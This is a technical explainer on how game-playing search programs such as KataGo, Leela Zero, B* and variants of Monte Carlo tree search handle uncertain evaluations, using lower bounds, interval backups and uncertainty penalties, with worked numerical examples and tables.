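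1. Find the most visited move at the root. This is the move to play unless another one overrides it.
2. Consider only moves with at least 15% as many visits as that one.
3. For each of these, subtract five standard errors from the average.
4. Prefer the move with the highest bound.

KataGo also randomises its choice slightly, more in the opening than later, so it is very likely but not certain to play its preferred move. These numbers may have changed since 2024. KaTrain, a Go study program that includes KataGo, had moved to KataGo 1.18.1 by August 2026.

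Barely searched moves need special treatment, since their standard errors are unreliable. KataGo's documentation includes a sample analysis in which the main move has 495 visits and a bound 0.007 away from its average win rate. The other three moves have one or two visits each, and their bounds lie exactly 1.0 away, the full width of the scale. Such a move cannot win on its bound, whatever its average. (The documentation warns that bounds can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, and that KataGo gives less weight to visits with uncertain evaluations.)

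Leela Zero reached the same result with a different method. In *Exploring LZ's search algorithm*, a forum thread begun in 2020, Spight and xela go through a log of the program's search one playout at a time. The first two evaluations at the root are 0.44 and 0.70, with an average of 0.57 and a standard error of 0.13, and the logged bound is −4,126. A third evaluation raises the bound to −18.6. These values fit Student's *t* distribution, which widens an interval when the standard deviation is estimated from few samples, with the chance of error set at one in 100,000. The multiplier *c* is then about 31,800 for two evaluations, 224 for three and 4.5 for a hundred. It levels off near 4.3, so with enough visits the two programs subtract similar amounts.

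### A worked example

Suppose the evaluations below every move have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the program subtracts five standard errors from each move's average. Move A has an average of 0.55 after 1,000 visits. Move B, which the search discovered late, has an average of 0.58.

| Move | Average | Visits | Five standard errors | Lower bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.55 | 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.518 |
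| B, if the search stops early | 0.58 | 200 | 0.071 | 0.509 |
| B, if the search goes on | 0.58 | 400 | 0.050 | 0.530 |

When B has 200 visits, its lead of 0.03 is too small to make up for its wider margin, so the program plays A. At 400 visits, B's average is the same but its margin is narrower, and the program plays B. If A stays at 1,000 visits, the switch comes when B reaches 264. Under the most-visited rule, B would need more than 1,000 visits, so the lower bound lets the program play B more than 700 visits sooner. Much of the strength gain plausibly comes from cases like this, in which the search has found the better move but runs out of time to give it the most visits.

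The 15% threshold can exclude the move with the highest lower bound. If a third move, C, averages 0.70 after 100 visits with a margin of 0.10, its bound of 0.60 is the highest, but the program ignores it because it has only a tenth of A's visits. Because the threshold is relative, it gives less protection in a short search. When the top move has 20 visits, another move needs only three to qualify.

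A standard deviation of 0.2 is also large for a quiet position. In KataGo's sample, the margin of 0.007 at 495 visits corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.03, assuming all visits had equal weight. If the example used 0.03 instead, B's bound would exceed A's as soon as B reached the 150-visit threshold. In quiet positions, then, the threshold determines when a newly found move can be chosen, and subtracting the margin has little effect.

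### A correction for sampling noise

Choosing the move with the highest lower bound is more cautious than choosing the one with the highest average, but often bolder than choosing the most-visited move, the rule it replaced. Under the most-visited rule, the final move is A, which has been thoroughly explored. Under the lower-bound rule, it can be B, even with less than half as many visits.

The lower bound penalises spread only while spread makes the average unreliable, so the rule also doesn't permanently favour safe outcomes. Consider the earlier choice between the lottery and a certain 0.4. If the search plays the lottery out at each visit, the lottery's bound after *n* visits is about 0.5 − 2.5/√*n*. The program therefore chooses the certain 0.4 up to 625 visits and the lottery after that, however long the search runs. With the earlier penalty on the spread itself, the program would reject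 the lottery at any number of visits.

The confidence margin shrinks with more visits even when the evaluator is wrong. In one endgame puzzle from *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025), losing moves kept high lower bounds even in long searches.

### What "confidence" means here

KataGo can override the most visited move even when the replacement is not practically certain to be better. For independent, normally distributed evaluations, the true mean would lie more than five standard errors below the average only about once in 3.5 million cases. This does not make the override practically certain to be right, for two reasons, the first of which applies even if the evaluations are independent.

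A comment in *gtp_example.cfg* describes the five as the number of standard deviations by which a move "needs to be better than another". Comparing two lower bounds requires a smaller lead than that. When B overtakes A at 400 visits, its lead is 0.03 and the standard error of the difference is √(0.0063² + 0.01²) = 0.012, so B is only 2.5 standard errors ahead. If both moves had 1,000 visits and the same spread, the margins would cancel and a lead of 0.001 would be enough. The five therefore controls how heavily the program penalises a move for having few visits, not how certain it must be that the new move is better.

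The second reason is that evaluations from one subtree are not independent samples. The positions below a move share most of their stones, and the same network evaluates all of them. If it evaluates a doomed group as safe, it will probably repeat the error wherever that group appears. Some evaluations are copies, because a plain tree creates separate nodes when two move orders reach the same position, and KataGo can reuse the stored network output for both. KataGo's later graph search removes this duplication by merging the nodes.

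Even a slight correlation between evaluation errors can make the lower bound much less reliable. Suppose B has 400 visits, each evaluation has an error with a standard deviation of 0.2, and any two errors have a correlation of 0.05. By the formula for shared errors in the previous section, the average has a standard error of 0.046, compared with 0.01 if the errors were independent. The margin of 0.05 is then only 1.1 standard errors, and the chance that B is worth less than its lower bound rises from one in 3.5 million to about one in seven.

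The order in which the search tries continuations also makes the evaluations depend on one another. In the first 100 playouts of the log that Spight and xela discuss, most visits go to one reply by White. Through playout 40, Black's main responses to it have win rates of 41% and 44% for Black. At playout 41, the search first tries a Black move with a prior of only 6%, and at playout 52 this leads to a position where White's win rate is 5.6%. A standard error computed at playout 40 would have measured the scatter among lines that all lacked this strong move.

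The missing move made White's reply look too good. A search can also make a move look too bad, and a lower bound does not help with that. Spight suggested a position from an 1861 game in which Leela Zero's network gives one Black move a prior of 70–80% and an alternative about 7%. In a search of 10,000 playouts, the alternative received 43. When xela played each move and searched from the resulting position, the alternative came out better for Black, at 46% against 41%. Part of the cause may be that the original search never examined a good follow-up for Black with a prior of about 1%, though xela did not think this was the full explanation. With 43 visits, the alternative would fall far short of KataGo's 15% threshold. Even without a threshold, subtracting a margin would only lower a value that was already too low.

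## Backing up lower and upper bounds in two-player games

A lower bound computed from a move's average and standard error ignores the structure of the tree below the move. In a two-player game, one strong reply can determine the move's value, no matter how many weaker replies are included in the average. The alternative is to give each leaf an interval that should contain its true value and pass both ends of that interval up the tree.

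Write *L(s)* and *U(s)* for the lower and upper ends at position *s*, always on the searching player's scale, and let *c* run over the positions one move further on. The backup is then

$$L(s)=\max_c L(c),\quad U(s)=\max_c U(c)\qquad\text{(searching player to move)}$$

$$L(s)=\min_c L(c),\quad U(s)=\min_c U(c)\qquad\text{(opponent to move)}$$

If every leaf's interval contains the leaf's true value, then every interval backed up from the leaves contains the true value of its position. When the searching player is to move, they can choose the move with the highest lower bound, so the position is worth at least that much. It is worth at most the highest upper bound, since no move is worth more than that. By the same reasoning, when the opponent is to move, the position is worth at least the lowest lower bound and at most the lowest upper bound.

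Suppose the searching player can choose A or B, and the opponent has two replies to each.

| Position | Estimate | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | 0.55 | 0.50 to 0.60 |
| A2 | 0.55 | 0.30 to 0.80 |
| B1 | 0.50 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| B2 | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.70 |

Taking the minimum of each end gives A an interval of 0.30 to 0.60 and B an interval of 0.45 to 0.55. A2 might be worth 0.80 to the searching player, but this does not raise A's upper end, because the opponent would then reply with A1. At the root, taking the maximum of each end gives 0.45 (from B) to 0.60 (from A). Ordinary minimax on the estimates selects A, by 0.55 to 0.50, although B has the better guaranteed value.

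### B\*: stopping when one move is provably best

This backup is older than Monte Carlo tree search. *The B\* Tree Search Algorithm* (Berliner, 1978; journal article 1979) gave every position an optimistic and a pessimistic value. Chess programs of the time stopped at a preset depth or effort limit, regardless of the state of the analysis. Berliner wanted the search to stop once it had enough information to choose a move. B\* stops when the pessimistic value of one move at the root is at least as good as the optimistic value of every other move.

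The search can work towards this in two ways. PROVEBEST tries to raise the lower end of the most promising move, the one with the highest upper end. DISPROVEREST tries to lower the upper ends of its rivals. In the example, A is the most promising move. DISPROVEREST would have to lower B's upper end to 0.30, which is impossible because B is worth at least 0.45, so the search has to examine A. Suppose it expands A2, and A2's interval narrows to between 0.35 and 0.40. A's interval then narrows to the same range, which is below B's lower end of 0.45, so the search stops and plays B without determining its exact value.

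Berliner tested several versions of B\*, each on 1,600 artificial trees. On the trees where a simple best-first search with the same intervals needed more than 1,000 nodes, the best version of B\* visited 32% as many. It gave up on 71 trees, while best-first search gave up on 226. The intervals in these trees were valid by construction. In another test, Berliner let 5% of nodes have successors whose range was 50% wider than the node's own, and the effort on large trees rose from 48% to 56% of what best-first search needed. These percentages measure effort, not how often the search picked a wrong move. Berliner accepted that invalid bounds can cause wrong choices, but saw no reason why these errors should be worse than those caused by any other estimate.

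Chess was harder than the artificial trees. Berliner and McConnell (1994), in *B\* Probability Based Search*, reported that attempts to use B\* in various games had met with no great success. The functions that supplied the bounds made errors, such as missing a threat of mate in two, and one move's interval seldom lay entirely above all the others. An interval also doesn't show how the values inside it are distributed. In one of their examples, a player has three moves that could each be worth anything from 0 to 99. In another, only one move has that range and the other two are much worse. The backed-up interval is 0 to 99 in both positions, although the player has three chances of a good result in the first and only one in the second.

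A revised B\* replaced the intervals with probability distributions and used shallow searches to set the bounds. The B\* version of the chess program Hitech scored 10 points out of 24 against the brute-force version, which also took over the B\* version's endgames.

A program can avoid invalid bounds by accepting only proven ones. *Score Bounded Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, by Cazenave and Saffidine, starts an unfinished position with bounds at the worst and best possible results, and sets both bounds of a finished game to its exact score. The search then backs up both bounds with the usual maximum and minimum rules. When the searching player is to move, the search can discard any move whose upper bound is no higher than the lower bound already secured. On a Go problem about a *seki*, a standoff in which neither side can safely capture the other, this pruning cut the playouts needed for a solution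 from 541,065 to 107,353. Steering the search towards moves with high upper bounds cut them further, to 9,208. The gain was more modest in full-size Connect Four, where a program with the bounds scored 114.5 points in 200 games against the same program without them.

The evaluator has no influence on these intervals, so its errors cannot corrupt them. However, a node's interval covers the whole scale until the search reaches finished games below that node, which rarely happens in the opening or middle game of chess or Go.

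### Best-arm identification: intervals from samples

Statistical intervals are better grounded than Berliner's guesses but less certain than proven bounds. Kaufmann and Koolen (2017) built a search on them in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Best Arm Identification*. Best-arm identification is a bandit problem in which the gambler must name the best machine at the end, and the payoffs along the way do not count. This suits a game program because losing a simulated game does no harm.

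Their tree is fixed in advance. Each request for an evaluation of a leaf returns a random result between 0 and 1, independent of the others, and the mean of these results is by definition the leaf's value. After *N* samples with average *μ̂*, the leaf's interval is

$$\hat\mu\pm\sqrt{\frac{\beta(N)}{2N}},\qquad \beta(N)=\ln\frac{m}{\delta}+3\ln\ln\frac{m}{\delta}+\frac32\ln(1+\ln N),$$

where *m* is the number of leaves and *δ* the probability of error that the user will tolerate. The intervals are wide because all of them have to hold at once, however long the search runs. With 1,000 leaves and *δ* = 0.1, a leaf's interval is its average ±0.30 after 100 samples and ±0.10 after 1,000.

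The version called UGapE-MCTS repeats these steps:

1. For each move at the root, take the highest upper end among the other moves and subtract the move's own lower end. This is the most the player could lose by choosing it. The move with the smallest such loss is the leader, and the challenger is the other move with the highest upper end.
2. If the challenger's upper end minus the leader's lower end is less than a tolerance *ε*, stop and play the leader.
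3. Otherwise, take whichever of the two has the wider interval and go down the tree from there. Where the searching player is to move, follow the highest upper end. Where the opponent is to move, follow the lowest lower end.
4. Sample the leaf at the bottom and update the intervals above it.

In the example, A could be worse than B by up to 0.55 − 0.30 = 0.25, and B could be worse than A by up to 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15, so B is the leader and A is the challenger. With *ε* = 0.2, the search would stop and play B. With *ε* = 0.01, it continues into A, whose interval is wider, and samples A2, the reply with the lowest lower end. B\* selected the same node. The other version, LUCB-MCTS, differs mainly in choosing its leader by estimated value.

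Kaufmann and Koolen proved that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the recommended move is within *ε* of the best. With that probability, every leaf interval contains its leaf's value throughout the search, so every interval higher in the tree also contains its node's value. When the search stops, no other move can then be better than the recommended one by *ε* or more. They also bounded the number of samples. A leaf needs more samples when the best two root moves are close in value, unless some move on the path to the leaf is a clear mistake by either side, in which case the search can dismiss the leaf early.

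Both versions, UGapE-MCTS and LUCB-MCTS, needed far fewer samples than FindTopWinner, an earlier algorithm that samples all surviving leaves equally and eliminates branches in rounds. On 10,000 random trees with ten moves per position and three levels, UGapE-MCTS used 142,953 samples on average, LUCB-MCTS 141,811 and FindTopWinner 2,254,560. None of the three recommended a wrong move, although the setting allowed errors in 10% of trees, which suggests the intervals are wider than they need to be. On a small tree with nine leaves, the new algorithms used about 2,400 samples, while the theoretical minimum for any algorithm with a 10% error rate was 457. The comparison excludes UCT because it has no stopping rule.

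A program with a time limit may have to choose a move before its confidence intervals separate. In *ε-Good Action Identification in Fixed-Budget Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Li, Nguyen and Jun (2026) studied the case where the number of samples is fixed, for trees with one move by each side. In each phase, their algorithm samples the remaining leaves equally, then drops the leaf that looks least relevant to the decision. Dropping single leaves carries a risk that ordinary bandit problems do not have. If the algorithm drops the opponent's best reply to a bad move, the minimum over the remaining replies rises and the bad move looks better than it is. The algorithm therefore removes a move together with all its remaining replies when every one of those replies meets the test for removal. Li and colleagues proved that the probability of a bad recommendation falls exponentially as the number of samples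 grows.

### The guarantee needs unbiased leaves

Both proofs define a leaf's value as the mean of its samples. In a real game, the relevant value is the result of good play from that position, which can differ from the sample mean.

A confidence interval computed from random playouts can exclude a position's true value. Cazenave and Saffidine describe a capturing race in Go that White loses even when moving first, so the position is worth 0 to White. White has a 45% chance of winning a random playout that starts with White's move. More playouts narrow the interval around 0.45, which is White's chance of winning when both sides play at random from the leaf onwards.

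A neural network's evaluations have the same bias without the noise. If the network evaluates a leaf worth 0.3 as 0.7, and the search counts repeated evaluations as independent samples, the confidence interval after 100 evaluations is 0.40 to 1.00, which excludes the true value. Evaluating different leaves does not help if the network makes the same error on all of them. KataGo gains 30 to 60 Elo by correcting for errors that recur with the same local pattern, which would not work if the errors in different branches were unrelated.

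A weaker guarantee holds if the bias has a known limit. If no leaf's mean is off by more than *b*, no minimax value in the tree is off by more than *b*, because taking a maximum or minimum cannot increase the largest error. The recommended move is therefore within *ε* + 2*b* of the best. This bound is still useful when *b* = 0.02, but when *b* = 0.4 it covers most of the scale.

The program could instead widen every leaf interval by *b* at each end. The intervals would then be valid again, but sampling could never make them narrower than 2*b*. With *b* = 0.1 and a small *ε*, the search would stop only if one move led all others by about 0.2, and many real decisions are closer than that. Widening the intervals also requires a trustworthy value of *b*, which has to come from an estimate of the evaluator's error at the leaf.

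### Whose pessimism

Berliner remarked that in a game "one side's optimism is the other's pessimism". B\* defines the optimistic value at each position from the viewpoint of the player to move, so one player's upper bound is called optimistic at one level and pessimistic at the next. Cazenave and Saffidine use both terms from the same player's viewpoint throughout. These conventions differ only in their labels if a program stores both bounds. However, many pessimistic backups store a single penalised number, and then the choice of viewpoint can change which move is chosen.

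Let *v* be the evaluator's estimate of a leaf on the searching player's scale, *u* its estimated error and *k* the size of the penalty. If the program always applies the penalty from the searching player's point of view, every leaf gets *v* − *ku*, whoever is to move. The program then runs ordinary minimax on these lowered evaluations, which is the same as backing up only the lower ends of the intervals. The opponent in the tree picks the reply with the lowest *v* − *ku*, so between two replies with equal estimates, it picks the one with the larger *u*.

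Alternatively, each player can subtract the penalty from their own value for a position. A leaf still counts as *v* − *ku* when the searching player chooses, but when the opponent chooses, the opponent's value falls by *ku*, so the leaf rises to *v* + *ku* on the searching player's scale. A programmer can easily implement this rule by accident, because many programs store each value from the viewpoint of the player to move and flip its sign at every level. Code that always subtracts the penalty before the flip will penalise the two players in turn.

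We can compare these rules by setting *k* = 1, letting *u* be half the width of each interval in the example, and adding a third move, C. Move C allows only one reply, C1, which has an estimate of 0.50 and an error of 0.20.

| Position | No penalty | Searching player's side | Side of the player choosing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| A2 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| B1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
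| B2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| C1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Move A | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Move B | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Move C | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Choice | A | B | C |

If the program subtracts the penalty from the searching player's value, it plays B and avoids the doubtful position A2. If it instead subtracts the penalty from the value for the player to move, the intended penalty becomes a bonus of 0.20 for C, and the program plays C, where the opponent has no choice and the evaluation is very uncertain. The result also depends on search depth. If the program looks one move further along C, to a position with the same estimate and error, the searching player is to move and C falls from 0.70 to 0.30. A rule that applies a penalty at every level alternately subtracts and adds, so much of the penalty cancels out over a long line.

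If the intervals are valid, taking the searching player's side gives a value that the player can secure against any opponent, including one who knows the true value of every leaf. The alternating penalty gives no such guarantee. One objection to taking the searching player's side is that it treats the opponent as seeking positions that the program's evaluator finds difficult. Real opponents do not know which positions those are, and may well prefer positions that they understand themselves. But *u* measures the program's uncertainty, and an opponent who knows exactly how to play A2 has no reason to avoid it. The alternating penalty would make more sense as a prediction of how a cautious opponent with the same doubts will choose, provided that the program then backs up the chosen reply's value without the bonus.

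A program that needs to be cautious on behalf of both players can calculate a separate set of pessimistic values for each. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) does this to compute strategies for both sides from a fixed set of recorded data. In a search tree, the lower ends of the intervals are the pessimistic values for the maximising player, and the upper ends are those for the minimising player.

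In the selection rule, however, a bonus for whichever player is to move only affects which positions the search examines. Kaufmann and Koolen's search descends the tree this way, choosing moves optimistically for each side in turn. KataGo does something similar with move probabilities trained mainly on positions where the player to move did surprisingly well. Its search uses these probabilities for both sides, which adds about 40 to 90 Elo. Berliner and McConnell instead let only one side be optimistic at a time in B\*, because they expected the search to spread too widely otherwise. Their program first looks for the searching player's best move against solid replies, then looks for a surprising refutation of that move by the opponent.

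Even a penalty applied on the right side should grow with the number of good replies the opponent has. Suppose the opponent has several replies with equal estimates, and their true values vary independently around those estimates with standard deviation σ. An opponent who sees the true values will pick the lowest, so by the same calculation as for the optimizer's curse, the position is worth on average 0.56σ less than the estimate with two replies and 1.54σ less with ten. With a single forced reply, the estimate is right on average. A fixed penalty of one σ at every leaf is therefore too large for forced sequences and too small for positions where the opponent has many good replies.

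## Penalising uncertain evaluations during backup

A program that uses minimax backup takes each node's value from a single leaf, so it can subtract that leaf's estimated error *u*. AlphaZero and most similar programs average hundreds of evaluations at a node, so they also need a rule for combining the uncertainties. That rule determines whether the penalty shrinks as the search continues.

### Epistemic MCTS

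Epistemic MCTS, which Oren and colleagues designed for AlphaZero and MuZero, keeps one extra number for each action in the tree. When the search adds a leaf, it records the variance of the predicted reward on the last step and the variance of the leaf's predicted value. (Both come from novelty measures and the uncertainty Bellman equation.) The backup then carries a variance up the path alongside the return. If the leaf lies at depth *l*, the return that arrives at depth *k* has variance

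$$\mathrm{Var}[G_k]=\sum_{j=k}^{l-1}\gamma^{2(j-k)}\,\mathrm{Var}[r_{j+1}]+\gamma^{2(l-k)}\,\mathrm{Var}[v_l].$$

The discount γ appears squared because multiplying a quantity by γ multiplies its variance by γ². The formula assumes that the errors along one path are independent. Oren and colleagues accept this assumption for a lookup table but not in general for a neural network. They offer a more cautious alternative that adds standard deviations along the path.

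An action's value *Q* is the average of *N* such returns. Write σ<sub>i</sub> for the standard deviation of return *i*. The same network evaluated all of them, so their errors may be correlated, and the variance of the average has to include every covariance. A covariance can never exceed the product of the two standard deviations, which gives

$$\mathrm{Var}[Q]=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\mathrm{Cov}(G^i,G^j)\;\le\;\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\sigma_i\sigma_j=\Bigl(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\sigma_i\Bigr)^2 .$$

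The average of the standard deviations is therefore an upper bound on the uncertainty of the average, however the errors are correlated. The selection rule (UCT or PUCT) then replaces *Q* with the score

$$Q_\beta=Q+\beta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\sigma_i .$$

For example, suppose an action has two visits and an average return of 0.60, with no discount. Both visits cross the same step, whose reward has a standard deviation of 0.1. The first visit ends at a leaf whose value has a standard deviation of 0.3, and the second at a leaf with 0.1. The standard deviations of the two returns are √(0.01 + 0.09) = 0.32 and √(0.01 + 0.01) = 0.14, which average 0.23. The action's score is therefore 0.60 + 0.23 = 0.83 with β = 1 and 0.60 − 0.23 = 0.37 with β = −1.

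The search favours uncertain actions when β is positive and avoids them when it is negative. Oren and colleagues designed the method for exploration and define β as zero or more. At the end of their derivation, however, they propose a negative β to give the value network lower, safer targets to learn from. They expect this to help most when a program learns from a fixed set of old data and cannot check its estimates by acting.

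In a board game, the program knows the rules and only the leaf values are uncertain. The score then reduces to the plain average of *v*<sub>i</sub> + β*u*<sub>i</sub> over the leaves. A developer could get the same number by adding β*u* to every output of the evaluator without changing the search. Storing the uncertainty separately lets the program search with one value of β and choose its move with another.

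The method's theoretical guarantee only partly holds when β is negative. Oren and colleagues prove that, when only the rewards are uncertain and their estimates are unbiased, setting β = 1/√δ (about 4.5 for 95% confidence) makes the highest optimistic score of any policy an upper bound on the best achievable value, with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof applies Chebyshev's inequality to the optimal policy and then takes the maximum over all policies, which can only raise an upper bound. With a negative β, the same inequality gives a valid lower bound for any one policy fixed in advance. But choosing the policy with the highest lower bound favours policies whose bounds happen to be too high, so the search can still pick a policy that it overrates.

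### Tests of optimism and a nearby test of pessimism

Oren and colleagues tested the method on two problems where a learner almost never finds a reward by chance. In the first, the learner writes programs in Subleq, a language whose only instruction subtracts one number from another and jumps if the result is zero or less. It receives a reward of 1 if the finished program passes every test and 0 otherwise. The memory holds 16 words and a program has at most ten, which allows about a trillion states. The easier task, negating positive inputs, has a known two-word solution, so a blind search would have to examine about 256 programs. The harder task, copying the input to the output, has a known six-word solution among about 16 million possibilities.

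Over 15 runs per method, AlphaZero with the uncertainty bonus solved the copying task with far fewer samples than AlphaZero without it. Two versions of the bonus measured novelty by counting earlier visits. One counted visits to the complete state, and the other used only the example input and output before and after running the program. The second found a correct program much sooner because it favoured instructions that changed the output. Both used the same search method, so the difference came from the choice of uncertainty signal.

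The second problem, Deep Sea, is a grid in which every move goes one row down and one column left or right. The only large reward is in the bottom right corner, and each step on the single path to it carries a small penalty. On a 40×40 grid, random moves find the reward about once in a trillion attempts. The table gives the average number of steps before the first success among runs that succeeded, and the share of runs that did.

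| Model used for planning | Uncertainty backed up through the tree | Uncertainty added only at the root | Ordinary search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True rules | 10,539 (94%) | 22,801 (91%) | none |
| MuZero's learned model | 14,339 (100%) | 29,945 (57%) | none |
| Model trained to predict observations | 15,241 (95%) | 22,497 (85%) | none |

The informative comparison is with the middle column, where the program searches in the ordinary way and then adds the network's own estimate of uncertainty to each move at the root. Backing the uncertainty up through the tree cut the number of steps by a third to a half, so averaging over many future positions evidently gives a better estimate than one network output. In the row for MuZero's model, however, the program could also run the true simulator to count its visits exactly, so that row tests how well uncertainty passes up the tree when the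 signal at each step is good.

A better uncertainty estimate should help a pessimistic search too. But when the estimate for a position is too high, a search that explores uncertain positions will visit it and gather evidence that corrects the estimate, while a pessimistic search will avoid it and gather none.

None of the experiments used a negative β. *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* contains the nearest later test, in which a program trains an ensemble of environment models and learns to control simulated robots from a fixed set of recordings. At each step in the tree, every model predicts the reward plus the value of the next state, and the program subtracts λ times the standard deviation of these predictions from the reward. The search then averages the penalised returns as usual. Because the penalties add up along each path before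 this averaging, the arithmetic matches Epistemic MCTS with β = −λ and the cautious rule that sums standard deviations.

The program averaged 80.3 on twelve standard tasks, against 76.5 for its best competitor, over three runs per task. Setting λ to 0 consistently lowered its average performance, which suggests that the unpenalised search was exploiting mistakes in the learned models. This is good evidence for a penalty inside a search that learns from fixed data. The results do not test Oren and colleagues' proposal, because the program trains its value network on penalised rewards rather than on lower bounds from the search. They also provide little evidence about games with known rules, where the search has no faulty model of the environment to exploit.

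### Independent and shared errors

Epistemic MCTS treats a node's *n* leaves as if they shared the same error, so if each leaf has a typical error of σ, their average does too. If the errors were independent, the average would have a typical error of σ/√*n*. The choice between these assumptions can change which of two moves the program ranks higher.

Suppose the leaves below move A average 0.55 with a typical error of 0.05, and those below move B average 0.60 with a typical error of 0.20. The program subtracts one standard error from each average. The table shows both scores as the search grows, with the better one in bold. The middle column assumes a correlation of 0.2 between any two errors below the same move.

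| Visits to each move | Independent errors (A / B) | Correlation 0.2 (A / B) | Fully shared errors (A / B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | **0.500** / 0.400 | **0.500** / 0.400 | **0.500** / 0.400 |
| 4 | **0.525** / 0.500 | **0.518** / 0.474 | **0.500** / 0.400 |
| 25 | 0.540 / **0.560** | **0.526** / 0.504 | **0.500** / 0.400 |
| 100 | 0.545 / **0.580** | **0.527** / 0.509 | **0.500** / 0.400 |
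| 10,000 | 0.550 / **0.598** | **0.528** / 0.511 | **0.500** / 0.400 |

If the errors are independent, B overtakes A after nine visits each, and the penalty is almost zero after 10,000 visits. More visits do not change the penalty when the errors are fully shared. In this example, A stays ahead however long the search runs if the correlation is above 0.11.

A penalty for shared errors falls only when the search reaches leaves with a smaller uncertainty *u*, such as finished games, whose value is certain. Even then, the penalty falls slowly because the old leaves stay in the average. If the first 100 leaves have *u* = 0.2 and the next 100 have *u* = 0.05, the node's uncertainty is still 0.125.

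Real evaluators seem to lie between the two extremes. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) reports that MuZero's value errors tend to grow as its learned model looks further ahead, but that the average of the errors along a line tends to shrink as more predictions are included. Some of the error therefore cancels. Other errors persist across many branches, as shown by KataGo's gain from correcting errors that recur with the same local pattern. A penalty of σ is then too large and σ/√*n* too small, by amounts that depend on how correlated the errors are, which may vary between positions.

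A penalty affects the choice only where *u* differs between moves. The harsher, fully shared rule carries any error in those differences into the decision at full size, while averaging under the other rule would at least shrink it.

### Wasserstein MCTS

Another method backs up a mean and a standard deviation together but treats the uncertainty as something that more samples remove. Dam, Stenger and colleagues (2023), in *Monte-Carlo tree search with uncertainty propagation via optimal transport*, represent each node's value as a normal distribution. The distribution at a position is the one with the smallest total distance to the distributions of its actions, with each action weighted by its share of the visits. Mathematicians call this a Wasserstein barycentre. For the distance that Dam and colleagues chose, it takes the power mean of both quantities:

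$$m(s)=\Bigl(\sum_a\frac{n_a}{N}\,m_a^{\,p}\Bigr)^{1/p},\qquad \sigma(s)=\Bigl(\sum_a\frac{n_a}{N}\,\sigma_a^{\,p}\Bigr)^{1/p}.$$

Here *m*<sub>a</sub> and σ<sub>a</sub> are the mean and standard deviation of action *a*, *n*<sub>a</sub> is its number of visits and *N* is the total number of visits. An action's mean is its average reward plus the discounted average of the means of the positions it leads to. Its standard deviation is the discounted average of those positions' standard deviations.

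With *p* = 1, the second formula averages standard deviations, as Epistemic MCTS does, but these deviations measure something different. Dam and colleagues model the variance of an action's value as falling in proportion to 1/*n*, so every node's distribution narrows to a single number as the search grows. This suits the highly stochastic problems they designed the method for, where a few unlucky outcomes can distort an average. Subtracting this deviation would penalise sampling noise, as in the first column of the table above, and the penalty would shrink to zero even if the evaluator were wrong throughout the branch.

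Larger values of *p* create a further difficulty when subtracting the deviation. Suppose a position has two equally visited actions, one worth 0.80 ± 0.05 and the other 0.30 ± 0.40. With *p* = 100, which is close to taking the maximum, the position gets a mean of 0.79 from the first action and a standard deviation of 0.40 from the second. Subtracting one deviation gives 0.40, although the player could choose the first action, whose lower bound is 0.75.

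Wasserstein MCTS chooses actions either by adding a multiple of the deviation to the mean or by Thompson sampling, which draws a random value from each action's distribution and follows the highest draw. On a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only the nearby part of the maze, Thompson sampling with *p* = 100 scored 77.7 after 65,536 simulations per move. With the same number of simulations, D2NG, an older search that also uses Thompson sampling, scored 72.2, the optimistic version of Wasserstein MCTS with *p* = 1 scored 54.6, and UCT scored 28.5. With only 1,024 simulations, D2NG led Thompson sampling with *p* = 100 by 71.6 to 67.4. These scores show that tracking a distribution can improve exploration, but they are not evidence about pessimism, because Wasserstein MCTS never subtracts the deviation.

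### KataGo's weighted playouts

Since version 1.9.0 in 2021, KataGo has given less weight to doubtful evaluations instead of lowering their values. It counts each evaluation as more or less than a full visit, depending on the network's prediction of how reliable that evaluation is.

The estimate of reliability comes from an extra output of the network. During training games, KataGo records the value that its search assigned to the position on each turn. For turn *t*, it then computes an average of the current and later search values,

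$$z_t=(1-\lambda)\sum_{t'\ge t}\lambda^{\,t'-t}\,V_{\text{search}}(t'),$$

with λ about 5/6 on a full-size board, so that about two thirds of the weight falls on the first six turns. One output of the network predicts *z*<sub>t</sub>. Another predicts the squared difference between that prediction and *z*<sub>t</sub>, in other words the network's own short-term error. KataGo's training procedure blocks the error output from influencing the value output, so the network cannot make its errors more predictable by changing its evaluations. There is a similar output for the error in the predicted score.

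In KataGo's documentation, Wu reports that the predicted error behaves largely as hoped, staying low in calm positions, rising when a fight breaks out and falling once the fight is settled. But the training target comes from KataGo's own searches. If the network's evaluation of a position is wrong and the search still has the same error several turns later, the recorded error is close to zero, and the network learns to predict a low error for such positions.

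During play, an evaluation gets a weight roughly in inverse proportion to its predicted error. KataGo adds a small constant to every predicted error first, which limits the weight of any single evaluation. If *w*<sub>i</sub> is the weight of evaluation *v*<sub>i</sub>, a node's value is

$$Q=\frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

and the sum of the weights replaces the visit count in PUCT.

Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty lowers the value of a branch whose evaluations are all equally uncertain, but weighting those evaluations by their reliability does not. Suppose every evaluation in a branch is 0.7 with a predicted error of 0.4, and that this error gives each a weight of 0.25. The weighted average is still 0.7 because the equal weights cancel, whereas subtracting the error gives 0.3. Weighting changes an average only when the evaluations differ in reliability, and it can raise or lower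 the result. For example, a reliable 0.6 and an unreliable 0.4 average 0.50 with equal weights and 0.56 with weights of 1 and 0.25.

The doubtful branch has less influence on the positions above it. If its parent has another branch with the same number of visits, a value of 0.5 and full weights, the parent's average falls from 0.60 to 0.54. If the doubtful branch were the worse of the two, the average would rise.

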